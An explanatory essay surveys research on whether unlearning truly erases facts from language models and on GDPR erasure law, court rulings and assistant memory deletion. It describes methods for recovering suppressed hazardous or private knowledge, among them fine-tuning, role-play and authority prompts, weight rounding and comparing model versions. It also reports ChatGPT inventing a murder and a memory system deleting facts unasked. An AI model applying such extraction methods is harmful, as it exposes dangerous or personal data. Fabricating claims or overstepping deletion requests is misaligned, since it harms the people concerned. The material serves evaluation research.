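### Teaching some of the facts back

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the phone numbers of forty choir members. A tester fine-tunes the model on twenty of the numbers, then asks it for the other twenty. The fine-tuning can't have taught the model the second twenty, because knowing one person's number doesn't help anyone guess another's. If the model now gives them correctly, they were still in its weights after unlearning, and the fine-tuning only undid whatever was keeping all forty numbers out of its answers.

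Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a test with this logic in October 2024. For facts that models had learned in pretraining, fine-tuning on some of them restored accuracy on the others to 88% of its level before unlearning. The figure includes lucky guesses. If a model originally got 70% of four-option questions right, 88% of that is about 62%, and guessing alone would give 25%. Counting only the part above guessing, the model would have recovered

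$$\frac{61.6 - 25}{70 - 25} \approx 81\%.$$

The test is only valid if the facts are independent of each other. If all the choir's numbers begin with the same five digits, the model will learn those digits from the first twenty numbers and guess the rest more accurately, even if it has retained none of them.

Jakub Łucki and others showed the same year that fine-tuning an RMU-trained model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects restored most of the lost ability. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post about research from the summer of 2024, helps explain why RMU is so fragile. When the researchers removed the meaningless activations that RMU causes on hazardous text, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge.

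### Harmless text that brings answers back

Fine-tuning a model on harmless text can restore forgotten information, which researchers call benign relearning. This matters even without an attacker, because people routinely fine-tune downloaded models for their own purposes. An earlier benchmark study had concluded that text restores more when its topic is closer to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this comparison was flawed because the sets of related text were larger, so the models had trained on them for more steps.

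With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as descriptions of the characters. Yoon and colleagues used the best score from any step. This treats all the texts equally, but because scores fluctuate, it makes recovery look somewhat stronger.

They suspected that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic, and tested this on TOFU's invented authors. Llama 2 7B had to forget ten authors, and the test asked for their full names, given a birthplace and date. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. Another asked for full names in the same wording, but of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ look, the researchers counted the single-character edits $d$ that turn one into the other:

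$$1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Identical sentences score 1. The set with the same wording averaged 0.45 against the test questions, and the set about the same authors 0.23.

Training on questions with the same wording restored more names than training on questions about the same authors, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-wording questions brought names back within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none. This is good evidence that the names were suppressed rather than erased, because they appear nowhere in the same-wording set and nobody could guess them.

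The comparison is less conclusive about the effect of topic. The set about the same authors included their names, but its questions went from name to birthplace, whereas the test went from birthplace to name. Language models are often bad at reversing a fact, so related text that went from birthplace to name might have worked better.

### Answers in the inner layers

A tester with access to the weights can look for the information inside the model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, first explain why the output can be clean while the inside is not. The last step of a language model turns its final activations $R$ into one score per token, $V = WR + b$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

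$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Suppose moving $R$ in a certain direction raises every score by the same amount $c$. This multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by $e^c$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. A model could therefore store a forgotten fact along that direction without affecting its output. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the leak through the output shrinks to zero as the scores become less sensitive to the direction, while the information in $R$ remains. The theorem shows that information can be hidden this way, but experiments are needed to show whether real unlearning methods hide it.

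The experiment used a probe at each layer, a small decoder trained to produce the answer from that layer's activations. Each probe was trained on part of the forget set and tested on questions from the rest. One news question was about the year a stag party took place. The correct answer was 2005, but models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a third method answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, respectively. A probe a few layers before the end produced 2005 for all three models.

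Simpler probes made RMU look successful because they only tested whether the activations favoured the right option in a multiple-choice question. Probes that wrote out full answers revealed a severe leak. However, they can overstate a leak when questions about the same news article are in both parts of the forget set, because one answer may help a probe produce another. Testing a model retrained without the articles would show how much the same probes can guess.

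Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, in public models that had unlearned WMDP's computer-security questions. Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. When the researchers left out the letters and compared the probability of each answer's full text, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

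Judging from the neurons, gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO seem to let the model work out the answer and then suppress it in the last layers. The methods that looked best on the ordinary exam seem instead to disrupt the model's calculation when the text is about computer security. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some answers.

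A model with no knowledge could still rank some answers correctly from their wording. That might explain part of the result for the 14 models, but not why clearing one direction improves the ranking so much.

### Indirect questions

A model that no longer says which country Louis Joseph was a citizen of may still say which continent the country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark of such questions, with six patterns of reasoning. A chain question links two facts, as in this example. An elimination question rules out the alternatives, and a backward question reasons from a consequence that didn't happen. The benchmark measures the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

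$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

A loss of 100% means that the model gets every question wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the six methods they tested gave these losses:

| Method | Direct questions | Chain | Backward | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 26.8% | 31.4% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 10.6% | 81.3% |

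NPO looks fairly successful on direct questions but much less so on backward and elimination questions. RMU barely worked on direct questions here, so its low figures elsewhere aren't a sign of hidden knowledge. RMU also damaged answers to elimination questions far more than answers to direct ones, so indirect questions aren't always an easier way to recover the information. Another method made Llama better at backward questions than it was before unlearning.

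Some of these questions are easy to guess. The name Louis Joseph sounds French, so a model that has lost the fact could still choose Europe. A question that rules out every possibility except one may give the answer away. Software checked that each of the benchmark's questions has a unique answer, but this doesn't measure how often a model without the fact answers correctly.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the one by Reisizadeh and colleagues, found that a model can use related facts it retains to infer a fact that seems to be gone. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the unlearning. If the goal is to match a model retrained without one record, the unlearning may have worked perfectly, because the retrained model could make the same inference. But this doesn't protect a person whose address the model can still infer, and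 a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge would have to remove the supporting facts too.

### Conversations

Most benchmarks include no follow-up to the model's answer, but people tell a chatbot that it is wrong or ask whether it is sure. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested such follow-ups on models that had unlearned WMDP's biology questions. In one version they asked the model to reconsider without saying whether its answer was right, and in another they told it when its answer was wrong and removed that option.

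The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama 3 8B. Gradient ascent and NPO both used a retain loss. The last column counts only the questions that the model first got wrong.

| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Wrong option removed | Wrong option removed, first errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.1% | 48.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 48.0% | 75.3% | 66.8% |
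| NPO | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 53.8% | 36.8% |
| Pure guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% |

RMU's score appears to double when the wrong option disappears, but a model that knows nothing would do almost as well. It gets a quarter of the questions right at first. On the other three quarters it picks from three remaining options, so its total is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

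Gradient ascent and NPO are well above this level. The best evidence against them is in the column for reconsidering. The models' accuracy roughly doubled when they were asked to reconsider, even though the request gave them no information about the right answer.

Some models' first answers may not have reflected their knowledge. Three models from separate runs each scored exactly 24.90%, as they would if each always chose the same letter. Any change that stopped a model from doing this would then reveal the knowledge it still had.

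RMU held up better partly because the model changed its answer in only 18% of cases when told that it was wrong. Pan and Wang also found that less knowledge came back after more aggressive gradient ascent and NPO, but that those models stopped responding to corrections. A model that doesn't respond to corrections may still have the knowledge.

They also held a longer conversation with the models before asking the test question. Llama's accuracy rose even when the earlier questions were about sociology and had a different format. Earlier multiple-choice questions on any subject restored Zephyr's knowledge, which resembles the effect of sentence form in benign relearning.

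### Rounding the weights

People often round a model's weights so that it fits on a cheaper computer, which is called quantisation. With a step size $\Delta$, each weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}(w / \Delta).$$

Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. Qian and colleagues explain that if these changes are smaller than the rounding step, rounding can make the unlearned model identical to the original. Suppose the step is 0.05 and unlearning shifts a weight by 0.001. The rounded value changes only if the shift crosses the midpoint between two steps, which happens for about $0.001/0.05 = 2\%$ of evenly spread weights. The other 98% round to the same value as they would have without unlearning.

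Zhiwei Zhang and others reported this effect in 2024. Models unlearned with methods that protect general ability kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, which allows 16 different values, they had 83%. Rounding to 8 bits reveals less of this knowledge because 256 values make the steps about 17 times finer, and roughly a third of the weights in the example would keep their change from unlearning.

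Unlike fine-tuning, rounding a model's weights can't teach it anything, so if an unlearned phone number reappears after rounding, it was still in the weights. A developer could make larger changes to the weights during unlearning so that the changes survive rounding, but these are more likely to harm the model's other abilities.

### What a fair control looks like

Fine-tuning on related facts, or answering correctly by luck, can make a successful removal look like a failure. The remedy is to run exactly the same test on a model that never had the information. Let $a_O$ be the original model's accuracy, $a_U$ the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack, and $a_C$ the accuracy of the never-trained model after the same attack. The share of the knowledge that really survived is about

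$$\frac{a_U - a_C}{a_O - a_C}.$$

Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model recovers to 60% after fine-tuning. If a never-trained model reaches 30% after the same fine-tuning, 60% of the knowledge survived unlearning. If the never-trained model reaches 55%, only 20% of the knowledge survived, and the fine-tuning taught most of the rest.

Such a control takes little compute to produce for invented facts like those in TOFU. For knowledge from pretraining, the best available comparison is a model trained on filtered data, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

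The lack of a control weakens a much larger claim in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. The researchers made Llama 3.2 3B forget two of TOFU's invented authors, about whom the benchmark has 40 questions. A second model then wrote prompts to get the answers out, for example by setting up a role-play or claiming authority, and rewrote prompts that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as leaks.

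| Method | Forget quality | Answers counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also teaches plausible replacement answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Gupta and colleagues may have understated the effect of unlearning, which looks close to zero in their results, because they didn't score a model that was never trained on information about the two authors. Such a model might do surprisingly well. For example, one question is about the gender of an author called Basil, which a model could guess from the name. In the TOFU experiment by Di Gennaro and colleagues, a model retrained without the forgotten authors still had an overlap of 0.399 with the true answers, because its wrong answers used much of the same wording. The leak scores in the Massachusetts study also follow word overlap closely,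 with a correlation of 0.92.

A manual check supports this. One person read ten of the answers without seeing their scores. The software had counted seven as leaks, but two of those seven were wrong answers. In one, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer, yet the answer scored 0.739. The software also missed one real leak. Ten selected answers are too few to estimate an error rate.

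Rewriting failed prompts makes false alarms more common. If a model that lacks the information still passes the threshold 30% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it passes at least once in five attempts is $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$.

Some of the leaks are certainly real. One model named the literary prize an author had supposedly won, and others repeated whole sentences from the data they were meant to forget. Prompts that did little more than ask for a full factual answer worked 77.5–82.5% of the time, so elaborate attacks weren't necessary. The high forget quality is also weak evidence of forgetting, because a test with only 40 questions is easy to pass.

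Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases, and the measured rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were exactly zero. The researchers measured these leaks by word overlap, which would miss a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese script if they compared it with an English one.

### Methods built to survive the tests

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes forgetting from suppression. Developers of more robust unlearning methods therefore choose their own tests, so two methods that look robust may have been tested against quite different attacks.

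In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) first ask why relearning works so well. They looked for the directions in which a model's activations vary most when it processes the forget set. For hazardous biology text, the strongest directions mostly represented broad ideas such as "virus" and common words such as "the", which also appear in harmless text, while the weak directions represented specialist details. In one model, ordinary unlearning methods put 33–41% of the measured change into the 50 strongest directions, and an attacker's fine-tuning put 34% there, so the attacker was changing much the same part of the model as the developer had.

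RepSelect keeps its changes mostly out of the strong directions:

1. Collect the weight changes that would make the model worse at the forget set.
2. Find the 512 strongest directions in these changes, with strengths $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the weakest of which is $\lambda_{\min}$.
3. Multiply the part of the change along direction $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$.
4. Apply what remains to the weights.

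A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps 5% of its change. With this method, about 6% of the measured change was in the 50 strongest directions.

Sondej and colleagues tested the unlearning method RepSelect using Deeb and Roger's approach, fine-tuning models on some hazardous facts and testing them on others. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the probability of the correct answer after this attack 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method did. Putting five or ten examples in the prompt hardly helped an attacker, and attackers who knew how RepSelect works did no better than those using ordinary fine-tuning. Scores on general knowledge stayed within 1–2% of the original.

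The large ratios can mislead because every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, the older methods achieved little on hazardous biology even before the attack, so the ratios there compare RepSelect with methods that had almost no effect. The comparison is more informative for abusive behaviour, which the older methods suppressed as well as RepSelect did until fine-tuning fully restored it.

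Sondej and colleagues also noticed that longer unlearning gave better results before an attack but worse results after it. A developer who picks the version with the lowest exam score may therefore pick one whose unlearning is easier to undo.

PARS, a method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, keeps training probes at several layers to extract the forgotten answers while it trains the model to make those probes fail. On TOFU, it stopped the model from giving the forgotten answers, and when the researchers sampled 64 answers per question, leaks fell by 82.7%. Relearning was harder to prevent. On the news articles, the model copied 61% less text after relearning than one trained with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist this attack, but its score for factual knowledge was only 19% lower. Some of that score doesn't come from memory, since a model that never saw the articles can also answer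 some of the questions.

TOFU and the news test both add the information by fine-tuning before trying to remove it. Deeb and Roger found that this can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge learned in pretraining, so Sondej and colleagues avoided these benchmarks. Good results for PARS on them are therefore only limited evidence that it would remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

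*Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that common unlearning methods create neurons that suppress an answer while leaving the original support for it in place. Its method, Ssiuu, penalises the model for building such neurons. Yoon and colleagues suggest the simpler fix of paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning. If the model learns to block one form of a question, training on that form can unblock it, and varied wording makes this harder. They report that paraphrasing also speeds up forgetting and does less damage to the rest of the model.

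| Method | Attacks in its published tests |
|---|---|
| RepSelect | Fine-tuning on related facts, examples in the prompt, an attacker who knows the method, rounding, fine-tuning on harmless text |
| PARS | Probes, repeated sampling, membership inference, fine-tuning on part of the forget set |
| Ssiuu | Fine-tuning on related private data, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions |
| Paraphrasing the forget set | Fine-tuning on harmless text |
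| Training a new model on the outputs | Fine-tuning on the forgotten subject |

The last row gives the other half of the experiment by Bruce Lee and others. Their imitator relearned quickly because it started with weights that held the knowledge. They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of an unlearned one, a process called distillation. The new model picked up the unlearned model's behaviour but not its hidden knowledge, and fine-tuning then took much longer to reteach the subject.

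Training a new model takes a lot of computation, so "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" also tests adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then training that copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures come from small models from which a language or a type of arithmetic was removed, but the method also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP benchmark. For companies that already train small models on the outputs of large ones, unlearning first would add little to the cost.

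Distillation removes only the knowledge that is absent from the teacher's outputs. The new model learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible tokens, including those the teacher would never choose. In the neuron study, 14 of the 23 models still gave the text of the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions the original model got right. Any of those 14 would probably pass the knowledge on to a new model if used as the teacher.

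## Requests to delete a person's data from a model

Few people can run a relearning test on a model. Someone who finds their phone number in a chatbot's answer can usually only ask the company to delete the number. The company may hold it in several places, and deletion means something different in each.

| Place | What deletion means there | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | Remove the page or mask the digits | The web page, which the next crawl can collect again |
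| Copies of the dataset | Every holder of a copy does the same | Copies that nobody can trace |
| Weights | Retrain the model, or use unlearning | Traces that fine-tuning may bring back |
| Later models | Leave the page out of the next training run | Text from the old model, if the new one trains on it |
| Answers | Block the number or the secretary's name | The number in the weights |
| Stored conversations | Erase chats in which somebody typed the number | Backups, or copies kept for a lawsuit |
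| An assistant's memory | Erase the saved note | Summaries and other notes that repeat it |

Datasets, conversations and memories are kept in ordinary storage, where a program can find and erase a person's data. Erasing the data there does not change a model already trained on it.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, for example if the organisation no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that they have since withdrawn. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for legal claims. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and it must also tell anyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

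Companies that train on web pages rarely ask for consent. They usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own reasons against the interests of the people in the data. The secretary would therefore probably object to the company's use of the number. The company would then have to stop using the number and erase it, unless it could show compelling reasons to continue.

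The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR works well for a customer file. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a "structural mismatch" between this right and trained models, and concludes that developers have to plan for erasure when they design a model. SISA, which trains separate models on separate shards of the data, is one such design.

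### Whether weights are personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a model's weights contain no personal data, so the right to erasure doesn't apply to them. In the Commissioner's account, software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model stores only numbers that describe how such tokens relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that person owns. According to the Commissioner, a token such as "ller" doesn't point to anyone in this way.

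Hamburg's data protection authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but doubted that this changed the legal position. The law considers only means of identification that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort, and an extraction attack might be illegal and take too much effort. On this view, a person can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model, and a company may lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully.

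The argument from fragments is weak. A text file also stores a name as characters that each identify nobody, and it still contains the name. The argument from effort is better, because many attacks need the original text or a large number of queries. But models sometimes produce memorised text without any attack. Hamburg also assumes that an attacker needs the training data to confirm a result, but anyone can check a phone number by calling it.

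The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, reached a different conclusion five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) accepts that a model's parameters can absorb personal data. It treats a model as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts their data from the model, and that a query returns it, even by accident. Authorities have to judge each model separately, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They may expect a public model to be more resistant to attack than one that only a company's employees can use.

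A model fails this demanding test if even one phone number can be easily extracted from it. GPT-J, which completed about one in six phone numbers in the experiment by Nazare and colleagues, would probably fail, while VaultGemma could reasonably claim to pass. Passing matters to developers because if they can show that running a model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful.

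VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) takes a position in between, arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. The same weights might then contain personal data when the choir's neighbours use the model, but not when an engineering firm uses it to summarise manuals. This fits how extraction works, but it would make erasure requests hard to handle, because the developer can't know who will download the model.

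### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

Later statements by regulators mostly follow the EDPB. Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI, 2025) said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a consultation on how to deal with this. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the French authority published a method in January 2026 for developers to assess whether the GDPR covers their model.

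The rulings that deal most directly with what model weights contain come from copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that training data can become embedded in weights and remain retrievable. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which also isn't an exact copy of a song. DWF (2025) reports that in the same month the British High Court declined to treat the weights of Stability AI's image model as illegal copies.

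In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, Simmons & Simmons expects the Munich reasoning to matter for data protection too. That reasoning undermines Hamburg's claim that a model stores only abstract patterns. But copyright protects works, and a phone number isn't a work, so a court would still have to decide whether a phone number in the weights relates to a person.

Courts in personal data cases have mostly looked at what happens before training. In 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on its users' public posts. Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and had let people object before training began (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A month later a court in Amsterdam temporarily barred Meta from using one man's data for purposes that included AI training. According to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)*, the court acted mainly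 because the use would be irreversible, and did not decide the underlying legal questions.

A person who only wants to keep their data out of the next training run may have to rely on national law. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the GDPR itself doesn't give people who haven't requested erasure a right to an injunction against future unlawful use of their data.

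Enforcement has achieved little so far. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided only that the authority lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only fine of its kind, so none remains in force.

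The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interest for AI training. The member states rejected this clause in April 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but approved a version of it on 21 October.

The privacy group noyb (2026) calls the result "digital expropriation" and says it would make nearly any use of personal data for AI lawful. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) is more cautious, noting that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could still object. The clause would affect erasure requests mainly by making it harder to argue that training was unlawful, so these requests would depend more on the right to object.

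The draft also covers sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in a training set by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This fallback is realistic, because unlearning often only hides information. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, so the wording could still change.

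### An invented murder

When a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, according to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Both claims were false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority. The complaint relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*.

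Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes the invented murder. The legal definition of personal data also covers false information. The EDPB includes inaccurate details that a model infers about someone, and the GDPR gives people a right to have wrong data corrected. Even Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that a person can demand correction of a chatbot's output.

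Techniques for removing data are poorly suited to this complaint. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that nobody knows how the answer came about, so there may be no page to delete. Even perfectly removing the true pages about Holmen might not help, because a model can make up what it hasn't learned, as VaultGemma did. Blocking the answer, or having the chatbot look him up before replying, would help more.

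### Orders to delete whole models

A regulator can also order a company to delete an entire model. The EDPB lists this as a possible penalty for unlawful training if milder measures, such as deleting part of the dataset or retraining, aren't enough. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered such deletions several times.

The best-known case is Everalbum, a photo storage company that used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition and kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the pictures from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions it had made of people's faces without their consent, and every face recognition model it had developed with its users' photos. The company, by then called Paravision, said its newest model used none of this data.

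In 2022 the FTC made the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 it made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete customers' images and the algorithms developed from them, after the chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. Companies report their own compliance to the agency, so the public record is less clear about what they deleted than about what they were ordered to delete.

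Deleting the whole model removes the need to check whether unlearning worked. But none of these three cases involved a large language model, and deleting one to remove a few phone numbers would be hard to justify as proportionate.

### What developers do with requests

People can use a form to ask OpenAI to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI warns in its privacy policy that it may not be able to correct every false statement, and offers to remove the person's information from the output instead. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as a criminal. Blocking a name is quick and works even for invented claims, but it also affects everyone else with that name and hides accurate information along with the false.

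noyb had raised this problem in an April 2024 complaint over wrong information about a person. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the person's name but couldn't correct the one wrong detail. *Generative AI and data protection* adds that the company failed to answer a request about what data it had processed.

The other common response is to exclude the data from the next training run. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic doesn't use deleted conversations for future training, but they stay in models already trained on them and in training runs that have already started. Meta's objection form, which the Cologne court considered, also worked only for data that Meta hadn't yet used. Old models eventually go out of service, which removes the data unless somebody has downloaded the weights.

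None of these policies promises to change the weights of a finished model for one person. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models to refuse requests for private people's information, but this only suppresses the information. The EDPB suggests that developers could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object, and could let people report the exact prompt that produced their data. A developer could then repeat the prompt after unlearning to see whether the data still comes out.

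Legal obligations can prevent even ordinary deletion. In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in the lawsuit by the New York Times and other publishers. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

### Comparing a model before and after deletion

Deleting data from a model can reveal what the data was. For example, Cao and Yang's spam filter stores only how often each word occurs, so someone who has the counts from before and after a deletion can subtract one from the other to get the words of the deleted email.

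A language model doesn't give up its data so directly, but the principle is the same. For a prompt $x$ and a possible continuation $y$, an attacker can compute

$$\log p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x).$$

The two models give most text nearly the same probability, so the result is close to zero. Suppose the old model gave the secretary's number a probability of 0.4 and the new one gives it 0.0005. That 800-fold drop makes the number stand out from other numbers the models might produce.

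In 2025 Xiaoyu Wu and others tested an attack of this kind on language models retrained without the deleted text. The attack uses the difference between the old and new models to steer the output towards the deleted text. In some cases it doubled the rate of successful extraction. Retraining therefore protects people's data from someone who has only the new model, but can expose it to anyone who also kept the old one.

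The risk that someone could recover deleted data by comparing model versions is greatest for open-weight models, because old versions stay in circulation. A developer who publishes a corrected version a week after a complaint also shows people which versions to compare. Handling many requests together, and releasing the result along with other changes to the model, makes the comparison harder. Training the original model with differential privacy would help more.

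### Asking an assistant to forget

Many chatbots now save notes about their users, such as an allergy or a home address, and add them to later prompts. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that these notes are usually kept in searchable storage, much like a conventional database, so the ordinary legal duties to correct and delete data apply. The notes can also be wrong. For example, if a user with a gluten allergy asks for a good cake shop for a friend, the assistant might drop the allergy from its notes.

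Assistants are very bad at erasing a note when users ask them to, though this should be far easier than changing a model's weights. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark with 50 long, artificial conversation histories and 135 requests to forget something. Each history has a second version without the requests. If a system can't recall a fact in that version either, it gets no credit for having forgotten it.

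They tested six memory systems with up to three language models, plus a setup without separate memory, where the model reads the whole history each time. The table shows some of the results as percentages. "Forgotten" means the assistant no longer gave the fact when asked directly, and "attacks resisted" means it also withheld the fact when asked trick questions, such as role play or yes-or-no guessing.

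| System and model | Remembered without a request | Forgotten on request | Other facts kept | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| LangMem, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 |
| Whole history, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 |

No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). This figure slightly understates how well the systems did, because passing requires correct answers to every question about a request, about 12 on average, and to three questions about unrelated facts. A system that got each question right 90% of the time would pass only about a fifth of the requests if its errors were independent ($0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$), though the systems are far below 90% on forgetting.

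Most of the systems fail because the request never leads to a deletion. The simplest system cannot delete anything, so it saves the request as another piece of conversation. Others compress the conversation into notes and never edit them again. LangMem does delete, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it also deleted facts nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. When users replaced an old fact with a new one, the systems running on the two stronger models usually gave the new value, but the old one remained in storage and attacks extracted it.

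Xie and colleagues tested tools that developers build into assistants, not the finished memory features of ChatGPT or Claude, and they tested only requests made in conversation. A user who deletes a saved note in the settings doesn't depend on the assistant to interpret the request, although the same fact may remain in a summary or an old chat.
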